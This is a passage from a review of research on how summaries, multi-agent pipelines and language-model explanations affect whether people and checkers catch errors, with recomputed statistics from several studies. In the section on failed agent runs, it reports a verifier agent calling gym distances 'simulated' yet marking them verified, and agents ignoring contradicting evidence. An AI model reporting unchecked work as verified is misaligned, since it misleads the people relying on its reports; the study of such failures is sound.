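Those hedges were unrealistically good, because the researchers knew which placements were wrong. When they based the hedges on the model's own uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at identifying errors (an AUROC of about 0.55), people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. The unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues studied had an AUROC of 0.56. An intermediary that deletes hedges of that quality probably does a checker little harm, but one that deletes a well-placed warning could do a great deal. Preserving hedges would therefore be more useful if upstream models were taught to express doubt accurately.

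The other experiment directly measured how much harder errors became to detect. For *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) collected 74 long Japanese health videos, 64 of them misleading and 10 sound. A language model judged each video from its title, its description and either the full transcript or another model's summary.

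| Text shown | Misleading videos caught | Sound videos wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 63 of 64 | 6 of 10 | 1.90 |
| Summary | 32 of 64 | 2 of 10 | 0.84 |

When the checker saw only a summary instead of the full transcript, it passed half of the misleading videos as sound. Part of the drop in detection came from a stricter threshold for flagging videos, since false alarms fell too. The d′ values suggest that the checker also became worse at telling misleading videos from sound ones, but with only ten sound videos, chance could explain the difference. The full transcripts weren't entirely raw, because a Gemini model had already corrected their transcription errors.

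The summaries contained far fewer conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "kind of" and "I wonder", and slightly more formal ones, such as "probably". Wake and colleagues argue against blaming the missed videos on the missing hedges. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries weren't simply more assertive. The summaries also lost emotional and social language, leaving a larger share of official and technical terms, which may have made dubious advice look respectable.

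A third version of the transcripts consisted of health-related sentences copied word for word, and its rate of hedging did not differ significantly from that of the full transcripts. With this version, the checker missed nine misleading videos, compared with one when it had the full transcript. In a sample of eight videos, this version left out 77% of the relevant sentences. Preserving the hedge in every sentence that was kept would not have prevented those misses.

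## Errors passed along a chain of AI agents

Many AI products run several agents in sequence, so one agent's rewrite becomes the next one's input. A wrong figure can then feed a calculation, and the calculation can feed an explanation, before anyone checks the result.

### One wrong figure at four stages

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives an example from financial analysis. A researcher agent extracts figures from a company's filings, an analyst agent computes changes and ratios, a writer agent turns these into a short report, and a reviewer agent approves it. Each agent sees only the text from the agent before it. The researcher agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold (the direct cost of making its products) as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion.

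| Stage | Claim in the text | What a checker needs to catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Costs were $71.2 billion | The filing, for a single lookup |
| Analyst | Costs rose 8.3% | Both years' costs from the filing, and the calculation |
| Writer | Costs rose 8.3% to $71.2 billion because of supply-chain problems | The filing, and a willingness to doubt an explanation that fits the numbers |
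| Reviewer | The analysis is well structured and soundly reasoned | The report itself as well as the filing |

A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure is right, costs fell by about 4%, and the writer has explained a rise that didn't happen. The report is internally consistent, which is all the reviewer can check without the filings.

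In Singh and Pawar's example, the writer's report still contains "$71.2B", which anyone with the filing could look up. They argue that the pipeline has destroyed the original checkable claim by this stage, but the claim becomes uncheckable only if a later agent drops the figure and keeps the conclusion.

### Detection at each stage

For the main test, Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the researcher's answers to 140 questions about real company filings. A program changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The Boeing figure is 12.8% too high, which is a smaller error than in any amount the program changed.

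The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and two checkers examined the text from each stage. The first was a GPT-4o judge that looked for suspicious claims without seeing the filings. The second was a numeric matcher, an ordinary program that compared figures with the known answers, the supporting evidence and the researcher's text from before the change.

| Text from | GPT-4o judge | Numeric matcher | At least one |
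|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most at the analyst's step, and the reviewer made little difference. Both checkers missed 82 errors (23.7%) in the final reports. Singh and Pawar say that every error was detectable at the first stage, but their breakdown lists seven errors that both checkers missed at that stage and at least one checker caught later.

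Better judge models caught more of the errors in the researcher's text, with detection ranging from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for a large Qwen model. Every model caught wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts, because a figure for a large company's costs can be 20% too high and still look plausible. Singh and Pawar estimate that the Qwen model would catch 60–65% of errors in the final report, but they projected this from the decline they measured and didn't test it.

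They also don't report how often the judge flagged correct figures. Without that false-alarm rate, we can't calculate d′, which measures how well the judge distinguished wrong figures from correct ones. The judge may have flagged fewer figures of both kinds once the text read like a finished report.

### Errors that left the text

These detection rates are percentages of all 346 errors at every stage. If the writer left out a wrong figure, the error generally counted as undetected, even when nothing false remained for a reader to find.

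Singh and Pawar don't say how many figures disappeared in this experiment, but they do for a later one in which the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no checks in place, a program found 96.8% of the planted figures in the researcher's text, 92.2% in the analyst's, 65.9% in the writer's and 60.7% in the final report. If the first pipeline lost figures at the same rate, the judge would have caught about 74% of the errors present at the first stage and about 84% of those present at the last, so detection of the surviving errors would have improved along the chain.

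That estimate is rough because the two pipelines used different models and the judge may have flagged claims based on a figure that was no longer there. Still, omission could account for much of the fall from 72.0% to 50.9%.

A missing figure doesn't show that the error is gone, either. None of these four possible final reports contains "$71.2 billion":

| Final report | What happened to the error |
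|---|---|
| "Costs fell 4% to $63.1 billion." | Corrected |
| No mention of costs | Left out, along with the true figure |
| "Costs rose 8.3%." | Still there, but harder to trace |
| "Boeing struggled with rising costs." | Still there, with no number to look up |

A program that searches for the planted figure treats all four cases alike. The last two best fit the paper's title, but the experiment didn't count them separately.

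### Checks at every handoff

The later experiment compared three versions of the pipeline. One had no checks, another had a numeric matcher after the reviewer, and the third had the same kind of matcher at each of the three handoffs between agents. When a handoff check found a wrong figure, it attached a correction for the next agent to use.

| | No checks | Final check | Check at every handoff |
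|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Internal consistency, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The comparison can't support that, because the final check couldn't correct the errors it found, so they stayed in the report. The 2.3-point difference from having no checks might also arise by chance between two runs of the same pipeline. In the first experiment, a similar matcher flagged 67.1% of the planted errors in the final reports, so a final check that could correct a report or send it back might have done far better than 58.4%.

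The handoff checks also had an advantage that real ones lack, because they compared each figure with the known answer and the text from before the tampering. This helps explain why only one of their 266 interventions (0.4%) rejected a correct value. That percentage is a share of interventions, not a false-alarm rate.

Reports scored lower on quality when the pipeline checked handoffs. Singh and Pawar put the loss at 0.51 points, comparing a score of 3.93 with the final-check version's 4.44. Compared with the pipeline that had no checks, the loss is 0.23. The size of the true loss is uncertain because the two pipelines without handoff checks differ by 0.28, although they should score the same. If the loss is real, one likely cause is that in 87 of the 266 interventions, the wrong figure was removed but the next agents didn't use the correction, which left a gap in the report. The scoring also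 rewards consistent reports even if their figures are false.

### Recomputing the four-state model

Singh and Pawar describe each error as passing through four states: raw fact, derived claim, narrative and invisible. They model this as a first-order Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the current state. The chance of surviving is then the product of the chances of escaping each check:

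> 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

The states are positions in the pipeline. Nobody classified individual errors by form, and a figure that the writer copies unchanged is still a raw fact.

The three escape rates also have the wrong denominators. Multiplying them makes sense only if each one describes the errors that reached that check, but Singh and Pawar divide by all 346 every time. Their figures for how many errors were still in the text allow a correction:

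| Handoff | Errors still in the text | Errors flagged | Escape rate, all 346 | Escape rate, errors present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 335 | 261 | 24.6% | 22% |
| Analyst to writer | 243 | 179 | 48.3% | 26% |
| Writer to reviewer | 85 | 37 | 89.3% | 56% |

Most of the 346 errors were no longer there by the last check, which flagged about 44% of the errors it could have found. The claim that nearly 90% had become unrecoverable is therefore wrong.

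With the corrected denominators, the product of the rates is about 3%, even further from the measured survival of 16.2%. One reason for the gap is that the checks miss the same errors. The first check missed 85 errors, and the two later checks together caught only five of those. If the program can't match "71200" with "$71.2 billion" at one handoff, it will probably fail again at the next. Overall, 23.1% of errors escaped all three checks, more than twice what the model predicts.

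Flagging an error also didn't reliably remove it. The first check flagged 261 errors, yet 243 planted figures were still in the analyst's text. At least 158 of those had been flagged, since the check missed only 85. Some may have been harmless, for example if the analyst quoted the old figure while correcting it. But the first check's high detection rate doesn't show that Singh and Pawar are right to claim it was responsible for most of the reduction in errors. The largest drop in surviving errors came between the analyst and the writer.

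### Agents that amplify or weaken errors

Agents don't all pass errors on at full strength. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure what each agent does to an error with a method called REPA. They run the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A model called the observer then scores how far each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. These scores give two estimates for each agent, A and M:

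> change in input = A × changes from the source and from earlier agents
>
> change in output = M × change in input

If there were only one kind of error, A and M would be single numbers. An agent with an A × M of 0.5 would halve the change, and an agent with an A × M of 1.2 would increase it by 20%, so the two in a row would pass on 60% of the original change. REPA tracks four kinds of error, including false facts and irrelevant content, and one kind can lead to another, so A and M are grids of numbers.

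REPA combines these estimates along the whole workflow to predict how much the final answer will change. Across three models, its ranking of test conditions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that went straight from the planted error to the final answer. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with average errors of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. Yu and colleagues also built ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions from ten subject areas and question collections. On this set, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

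On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points when the error was in the input that agents shared, but by only about 2 to 4 points when just one agent received it. This is presumably because agents with clean input could outweigh the misled one. Singh and Pawar planted each error in one place in their pipeline, but no later agent had a clean copy, so their setup resembles the case of shared input.

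REPA measures how much a text changes, not how easily a checker would notice the change. Changing $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion is a small edit that few readers would question. The observer model can also make mistakes. Its scores agreed well with those of two other models on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect) but less well on hallucinations (0.60). This comparison didn't cover the older scores behind the 0.84 correlation.

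### Repeated rewriting without a planted error

Rewriting can also create errors in a correct text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one original news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, the item described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation.

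The number 50,000 appeared in every version shown, first as the value of a car, then as damage, a fine and a payment. A matcher that checked only for the number would have found no error except the currency sign.

Accuracy fell faster when text was translated through Thai than through French. In chains that mixed both languages and two models, only about 6% of the claims still agreed with the original after ten rounds. The models had seven to nine billion parameters and are now old, so current ones would probably do much better. Tighter instructions and a temperature near zero both helped. At that temperature, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds of translation through French and then held steady, so extra rewrites don't always add errors.

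Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked at tone, difficulty and length instead of accuracy. Six models rephrased, continued or took inspiration from 20 texts, 50 times in a row. For each property, the researchers fitted a line:

> final value = I + s × starting value

If s is close to 1, the final text still reflects the original, but if s is 0.2, two texts that start 100 points apart end 20 points apart. Perez and colleagues use "attractor" for the value that texts converge toward, and measure its strength as 1 − s. Rude or hostile language had the strongest attractor and quickly disappeared. Rephrasing had weaker effects than the more open-ended tasks.

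A strong attractor, which pulls a property of the text toward the same value with each rewrite, makes errors harder to detect when that property is a sign of error. If every customer complaint comes out polite, a manager can no longer use tone to pick out the ones that describe a serious fault. Perez and colleagues found that some changes were small after one rewrite and large after many, so a test of a single agent can miss them. They didn't measure factual accuracy, and their results don't show that false claims survive better than true ones.

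### When later agents remove errors

In another experiment, errors became less common along the chain. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had two or three agents answer general-knowledge questions in turn. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The subjects were familiar, such as photosynthesis and DNA, so a later agent could recognise a mistake from its training. An agent is much less likely to know an obscure figure from a company's accounts. These agents had information from outside the previous agent's text, which is one way an intermediary can make up for evidence lost earlier.

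Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. An agent can lower the hallucination score by either correcting a doubtful claim or deleting it, and the averages don't show which happened.

Agents don't always act on evidence of an error. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had a model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. In 60 of those, agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

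An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had led to the previous one. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the model placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake 59% of the time. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison for the model's other judgements, such as whether agents used the evidence.

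They also found that ordinary software can hide a failure. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written, and nothing in that answer showed that the run had failed.

### Where to put the checks

Singh and Pawar recommend prioritizing a check after the researcher agent. Although their model is faulty, this is good advice for figures taken from a source, because they are simple to look up at that point and correcting them there keeps errors out of every later calculation. But their experiment favours early checks, because every planted error was in place before the first check ran. If the analyst agent divides two correct figures wrongly, a check on the researcher's text can't catch the mistake. Calculations therefore need a check after the analyst,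 and explanations need one after the writer agent.

Each check needs something to compare the text with, such as the filing or the inputs to a calculation. A model analysed Wang and colleagues' failed runs and chose the most direct remedy for each of the 95 cases. It most often chose a rule that agents must record a source for every stored fact (20 cases), but nobody reran the agents with that rule in place.

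Another option is for an agent to ask a question before the work moves on. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask for clarification, whom to ask and what to say. They first examined 824 records of agents working together and sorted the handoff errors into four types:

- distorted or false content (36.8%)
- missing details, such as a unit or condition (29.1%)
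- names or references that the agents understood differently (27.3%)
- tasks given to an agent that lacked the skill (6.8%)

Adding AgentAsk to four existing systems raised their average scores on five sets of maths, knowledge and programming problems by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Using GPT-5 to ask the questions instead raised scores by 4.4 to 4.7 points but cost more. In one comparison, GPT-5 increased running time by 29%, while AgentAsk increased it by 8%.

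AgentAsk apparently resolved 75.4% of cases of distorted content and 82.5% of cases of missing detail. "Resolved" means that the handoff needed no further question, which doesn't prove that the answer was true. If AgentAsk asked the researcher to confirm Boeing's costs, the question would help only if the researcher went back to the filing. If the researcher only reread its own note, it would confirm the $71.2 billion written there.

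Giving evidence to every agent may be unnecessary. When Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to one agent chosen with REPA, accuracy averaged 19 percentage points higher than without retrieval, and token use was 16% higher. Giving the documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them to one. Accuracy was clearly higher for one of the three models, slightly higher for another and lower for the third. These runs contained no planted errors, so they show where evidence improves answers but only suggest where a check would be most useful.

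A final check can still catch errors from any earlier step if the checker has the sources and can send the report back. When $71.2 billion is corrected to $63.1 billion, the 8.3% rise must also become a 4% fall, and the supply-chain explanation must be removed. Without a list of the claims that depend on each figure, a final checker could easily correct the number and leave the false claims based on it in place.

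## How fluent explanations affect the people and models who check them

A checker can have all the evidence needed to reject a claim and still accept it because the text reads well. In machine translation, for example, researchers separate fluency (how natural a text sounds) from adequacy (how much of the original meaning it keeps). A reader who doesn't know the source language can judge fluency quickly but has almost no way to judge adequacy.

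### Translations that read well

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, measured how clumsy translations and fluent but misleading ones affect trust. In their pilot study, 89 people read five machine-translated news passages. For each passage, they rated their trust in the translation and in the system, then saw a human translation and rated both again. The first, second, third and fifth translations were good for everyone. The fourth was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but misleading for the last.

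The clumsy passage cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, although trust recovered at the next good passage. The misleading passage cut trust by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation.

Readers had little reason to doubt the misleading passage until they saw the human translation, which gave the correct meaning. Although the translation contradicted the passage, readers' average trust in the passage stayed about the same, at 3.00 before they saw the translation and 3.11 after.

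The pilot used only one example of each kind of error. Nobody checked whether readers understood the human translation, so some may have missed the contradiction. The clumsy passage was also so hard to follow that half of the readers who understood all the good passages answered the question about it wrongly. They may have lost trust because they couldn't work out the meaning, not just because of the style.

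Giving readers more information doesn't necessarily help them catch errors. A common check is back-translation, in which a system translates its own output back into the user's language. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues in which back-translations increased people's trust but didn't help them find or improve poor translations. It also describes a test of hospital discharge instructions in which Google Translate turned "hold the kidney medicine", meaning stop taking it, into Chinese for "keep taking kidney medicine", which is an equally natural thing for a doctor to write.

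Deng and colleagues interviewed 20 US clinicians about how they cope with language barriers. Some used machine translation only for languages they partly knew, so they could judge the result. When working through interpreters, clinicians often asked patients to repeat the treatment plan in their own words. This tests whether the patient understood the plan, however fluent the translation sounds.

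### Explanations and the cost of checking

Developers often add explanations to an AI's advice, hoping that a flawed explanation will reveal a wrong answer. If this worked, it would reduce overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on three tasks. People judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions, so blindly following the AI was not the best strategy.

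Each condition had about 100 participants. Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases. For logic questions, a researcher prepared an argument of one or two sentences for whichever answer the AI had chosen, even when it was wrong.

Explanations didn't significantly improve people's accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the AI's confidence alone and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting its answer. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

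Book reviews were an exception, because explanations improved accuracy there by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes were easy to spot, so participants learned to discount its advice. Their summary that explanations made people accept recommendations "regardless of its correctness" therefore doesn't fit all three tasks.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) found conditions in which explanations did help. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, usually set to be right 80% of the time, suggested an exit and highlighted a path to it as an explanation. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

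The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Overall accuracy also rose, so people weren't just rejecting more suggestions.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Participants who received the path as a list of words, such as "left, up, right", overrelied about as much as people with no explanation. The list described the same route as the line, so no evidence was lost, but participants had to trace every step by hand to use it.

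Another version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw this version, and each saw about three wrong suggestions. The blue also appeared only when the AI was wrong, which made it a perfect warning. A simple program can detect a path through a wall, but few explanations outside mazes have a step so easy to test.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results in terms of costs and benefits. In simplified form, a person checks an answer when

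> p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, q is the chance that checking reveals the error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. In one study, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always leads to the right exit, a check is worth 0.2 cents at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. People overrelied less at the higher rate.

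The two groups' findings agree if what matters is the effort of checking. Judging a short argument about a logic question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so the explanation hardly makes checking easier. It may also reduce the chance of catching a mistake, because a good argument for a wrong answer can hide it. The highlighted path through a large maze makes checking much easier and shows whether the answer is right.

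When an intermediary turns a chart or table into prose, the prose may be faithful and pleasant to read but harder to check than the original, just as a written path through a maze is harder to check than one drawn on the maze.

### Explanations from language models

Language models can write a plausible explanation for almost any answer. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 306 people assessed loan applications with advice from an AI, and some could ask a language model questions about that advice. According to *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin et al., 2025), the language model's natural, persuasive answers led people to trust the advice even when it was wrong.

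People can also notice a problem and carry on. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people did quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips using a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. The people who overrelied on it most tended not to read the task properly, to copy whole paragraphs, and to accept false statements despite hesitating over them.

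The content of an explanation affects how much people rely on an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Kim and colleagues that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources, or inconsistencies in the explanation, reduced reliance on the wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes explanations that relate the evidence to an AI fact-check's verdict from those that relate it to the model's uncertainty about that verdict.

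Palod and colleagues ran an experiment with difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The five groups had about 25 people each.

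In the table, a rejected answer counts as flagged, and a higher d′ means people were better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 |
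| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 |

Every kind of text that Palod and colleagues tested raised d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the full reasoning raised it slightly more than the two-sided arguments did. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers, while their acceptance of wrong ones hardly changed (54.0%, against 54.2% with no explanation). The d′ values therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell right from wrong.

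The one-sided argument fits the description better because it made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, though the effect was larger for right ones. With roughly 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, even the largest difference in d′ could be due to chance, and the main results include no significance tests.

People's ratings were a poor guide to which explanation helped them. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 56.5% of the time, although they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with the full reasoning (it had the higher d′). A developer who chose between the two by asking users would have picked the one-sided argument. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they judged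 the answer correctly 66.7% of the time.

### Turning feature attributions into prose

Many forecasting programs produce a number without giving a reason. Feature attributions are a common way to explain the number. A feature is one of the program's inputs, such as the time of year, and an attribution is the amount by which that input raised or lowered the result.

The best-known method is SHAP, which divides credit among the features by adding them one at a time and averaging each one's effect over the possible orders. Suppose a program forecasts a household's electricity use from the season and last week's use. With neither, it would predict 100 kWh. With only the season it would predict 120, with only last week's use 90, and with both 130. Adding the season changes the forecast by +20 if it comes first and +40 if it comes second, so the season's SHAP value is the average, +30. Adding last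 week's use changes the forecast by −10 if it comes first and +10 if it comes second, which averages to zero. The two values add up to the 30 kWh between the starting point and the forecast.

For n features, the value of feature i is

> φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. f(S) is the program's forecast using only those features. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

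In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP to forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. For one week in November 2009, the starting point was 177.4 kWh. The time of year added 24.0, electricity use six weeks earlier subtracted 13.5, and use in the previous week subtracted 11.8. Six other features had smaller effects, bringing the forecast to 175.4 kWh.

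Lists like this are hard to read without statistical training, so developers give them to a language model to explain. Lukassen and colleagues sent the model the forecast, the inputs, the SHAP values and the program's past accuracy. They asked for up to six bullet points telling a lay reader why the program made the forecast and how far to trust it. For the November week, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote, "You can reasonably trust the prediction", and suggested a margin of 25 kWh either way. Actual use was 208.2 kWh, about 33 kWh above the forecast.

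SHAP values describe how a program used its inputs but don't show whether the inputs were right. If a broken meter reports very low use, the SHAP values will correctly show that low use pulled the forecast down. A faithful explanation then makes a forecast based on false data sound reasonable.

### Five tests on energy forecasts

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether this kind of prose helps readers make decisions. An earlier study by the same group had found that automatic graders rated it highly, at 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5. In the new study, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and also acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgements across five tasks based on 60 weekly forecasts.

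| Task | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with a placebo for comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) |
| Predict how changed inputs would move the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts made from tampered inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

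In the fourth task, the prose accompanied only the examples. None of the differences in the first four tasks was statistically significant, so Lukassen and colleagues found no benefit from the prose.

However, the tests couldn't rule out a modest benefit. Judges with prose had the same instructions and information in the first two tasks, yet scored 39.2% in one and 47.9% in the other. That gap of 8.7 percentage points is larger than any difference between prose and no prose in the first four tasks.

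The placebo in the second task was an explanation of a different week's forecast. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no text, 3.95 with the matching explanation and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content.

The evidence for this is weak. The placebo's effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and in the first task, adding prose to the full data didn't significantly raise confidence (p = 0.62). The judges may also have had little reason to notice a mismatched explanation, since they already had the correct inputs and SHAP values.

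For the fifth task, the researchers replaced the household's recent consumption with extreme values, abnormally low for winter weeks and abnormally high for summer weeks. They reran the forecasting program and SHAP on these inputs, and the models wrote new explanations. The judges then labelled each forecast as reliable or unreliable. They always saw the inputs and SHAP values, and in some conditions also the written explanations.

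With prose explanations, the share of tampered forecasts recognised fell from 30% to 15%. Lukassen and colleagues had expected that a model might point out that such inputs were odd, since homes usually need more energy in winter. Instead, the explanations presented the misleading attributions as sensible.

### Worse judgement, or fewer objections?

Lukassen and colleagues say that the prose reduced the judges' ability to flag unreliable forecasts. But the judges also wrongly flagged fewer clean forecasts, with false alarms falling from 5% to 1.7%. Counting both kinds of flag changes the picture:

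| Judge and text | Tampered forecasts flagged | Clean forecasts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges, no prose | 36 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 1.12 |
| Both judges, prose | 36 of 240 | 4 of 240 | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no prose | 33 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prose | 35 of 120 | 4 of 120 | 1.29 |
| GPT-4o, no prose | 3 of 60 | 0 of 60 | undefined |
| GPT-4o, prose | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | undefined |

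For the two judges together, d′ hardly changed, so the prose may have made them more willing to call a forecast reliable without making them worse at telling clean forecasts from tampered ones. With a d′ of 1.09, they would have recognised about 29% of the tampered forecasts if they had kept their false-alarm rate at 5%, almost as many as without the prose.

The paper's main statistical test can't separate these possibilities. It showed that prose affected accuracy differently on clean and tampered forecasts (p = 0.002), but a judge who simply objects less often will produce the same pattern, becoming more accurate on clean forecasts and less accurate on tampered ones.

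A comparison of odds, which doesn't assume bell curves, gives a result in the same direction. Without prose, the odds of flagging a tampered forecast were 8.1 times the odds of flagging a clean one. With prose, the ratio was 10.4.

But the counts are too small to show that the judges' discrimination was unaffected. One more false alarm with prose would lower the combined d′ to 1.00, and one fewer would raise it to 1.21. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, a rough 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ runs from a loss of 0.85 to a gain of 0.6, so a substantial loss is still possible.

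Combining the results also hides how much the judges differed. GPT-4o called almost everything reliable, with or without prose, so nearly all the evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and people might respond differently.

A better test would ask judges to rate how suspicious each forecast looks instead of answering yes or no, so that researchers could compare hit rates at the same false-alarm rate. It would also include a condition in which judges see only the prose. The judges in this experiment always had the underlying data, so it measured whether prose distracts a checker from available evidence, but not what happens when prose replaces that evidence, as it would for many readers.

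The prose did harm even if it only made the judges less willing to object, because the share of tampering they missed rose from 70% to 85%. If that was its only effect, telling the judges how often the data are faulty might restore their caution.

One proposal from Lukassen and colleagues is to show a separate warning before the prose when inputs fall outside the range on which the program was trained. This could help whether or not the judges' discrimination also suffered. The judges' messages don't appear to have included a normal range for weekly electricity use, so the warning would give them information they lacked.

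### Faster work at a bank

Prose explanations also save time, which the people who work with them value. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts move the proceeds of fraud. A program scores customers using 280 features. A language model then turns the ten largest SHAP values for each alert into a short list of red flags, with reasons and references to the features.

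An analyst could now read about "a sudden spike in inflows" compared with the account's usual activity, instead of having to interpret a SHAP chart bar labelled "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum". The bank's three analysts said they formed a first hypothesis faster than with the charts and found the work less tiring. They also said the explanations drew their attention to warning signs they didn't normally monitor. If analysts would otherwise ignore the charts, readable prose could help them find more errors.

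The system had been running for only a month, during which analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts as money mules, compared with 61% under the old rules. The scoring program changed along with the explanations, so the improvement is weak evidence about the prose's effect. Nobody timed the analysts or compared their decisions with and without the prose.

The 89% figure may depend partly on how the explanations were written. Analysts read a list of reasons for suspicion before deciding which alerts to confirm. If one-sided explanations make people more likely to agree, some alerts about innocent customers could have been counted as successes.

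The explanations also contained errors. Independent evaluators scored three models on 20 alerts, and the bank chose the one with the highest factual accuracy, 4.20 out of 5. All three models sometimes exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misread ratios of money coming in to money going out. Every alert involved a confirmed money mule, so the evaluation couldn't show whether the explanations would help an analyst clear an innocent customer.

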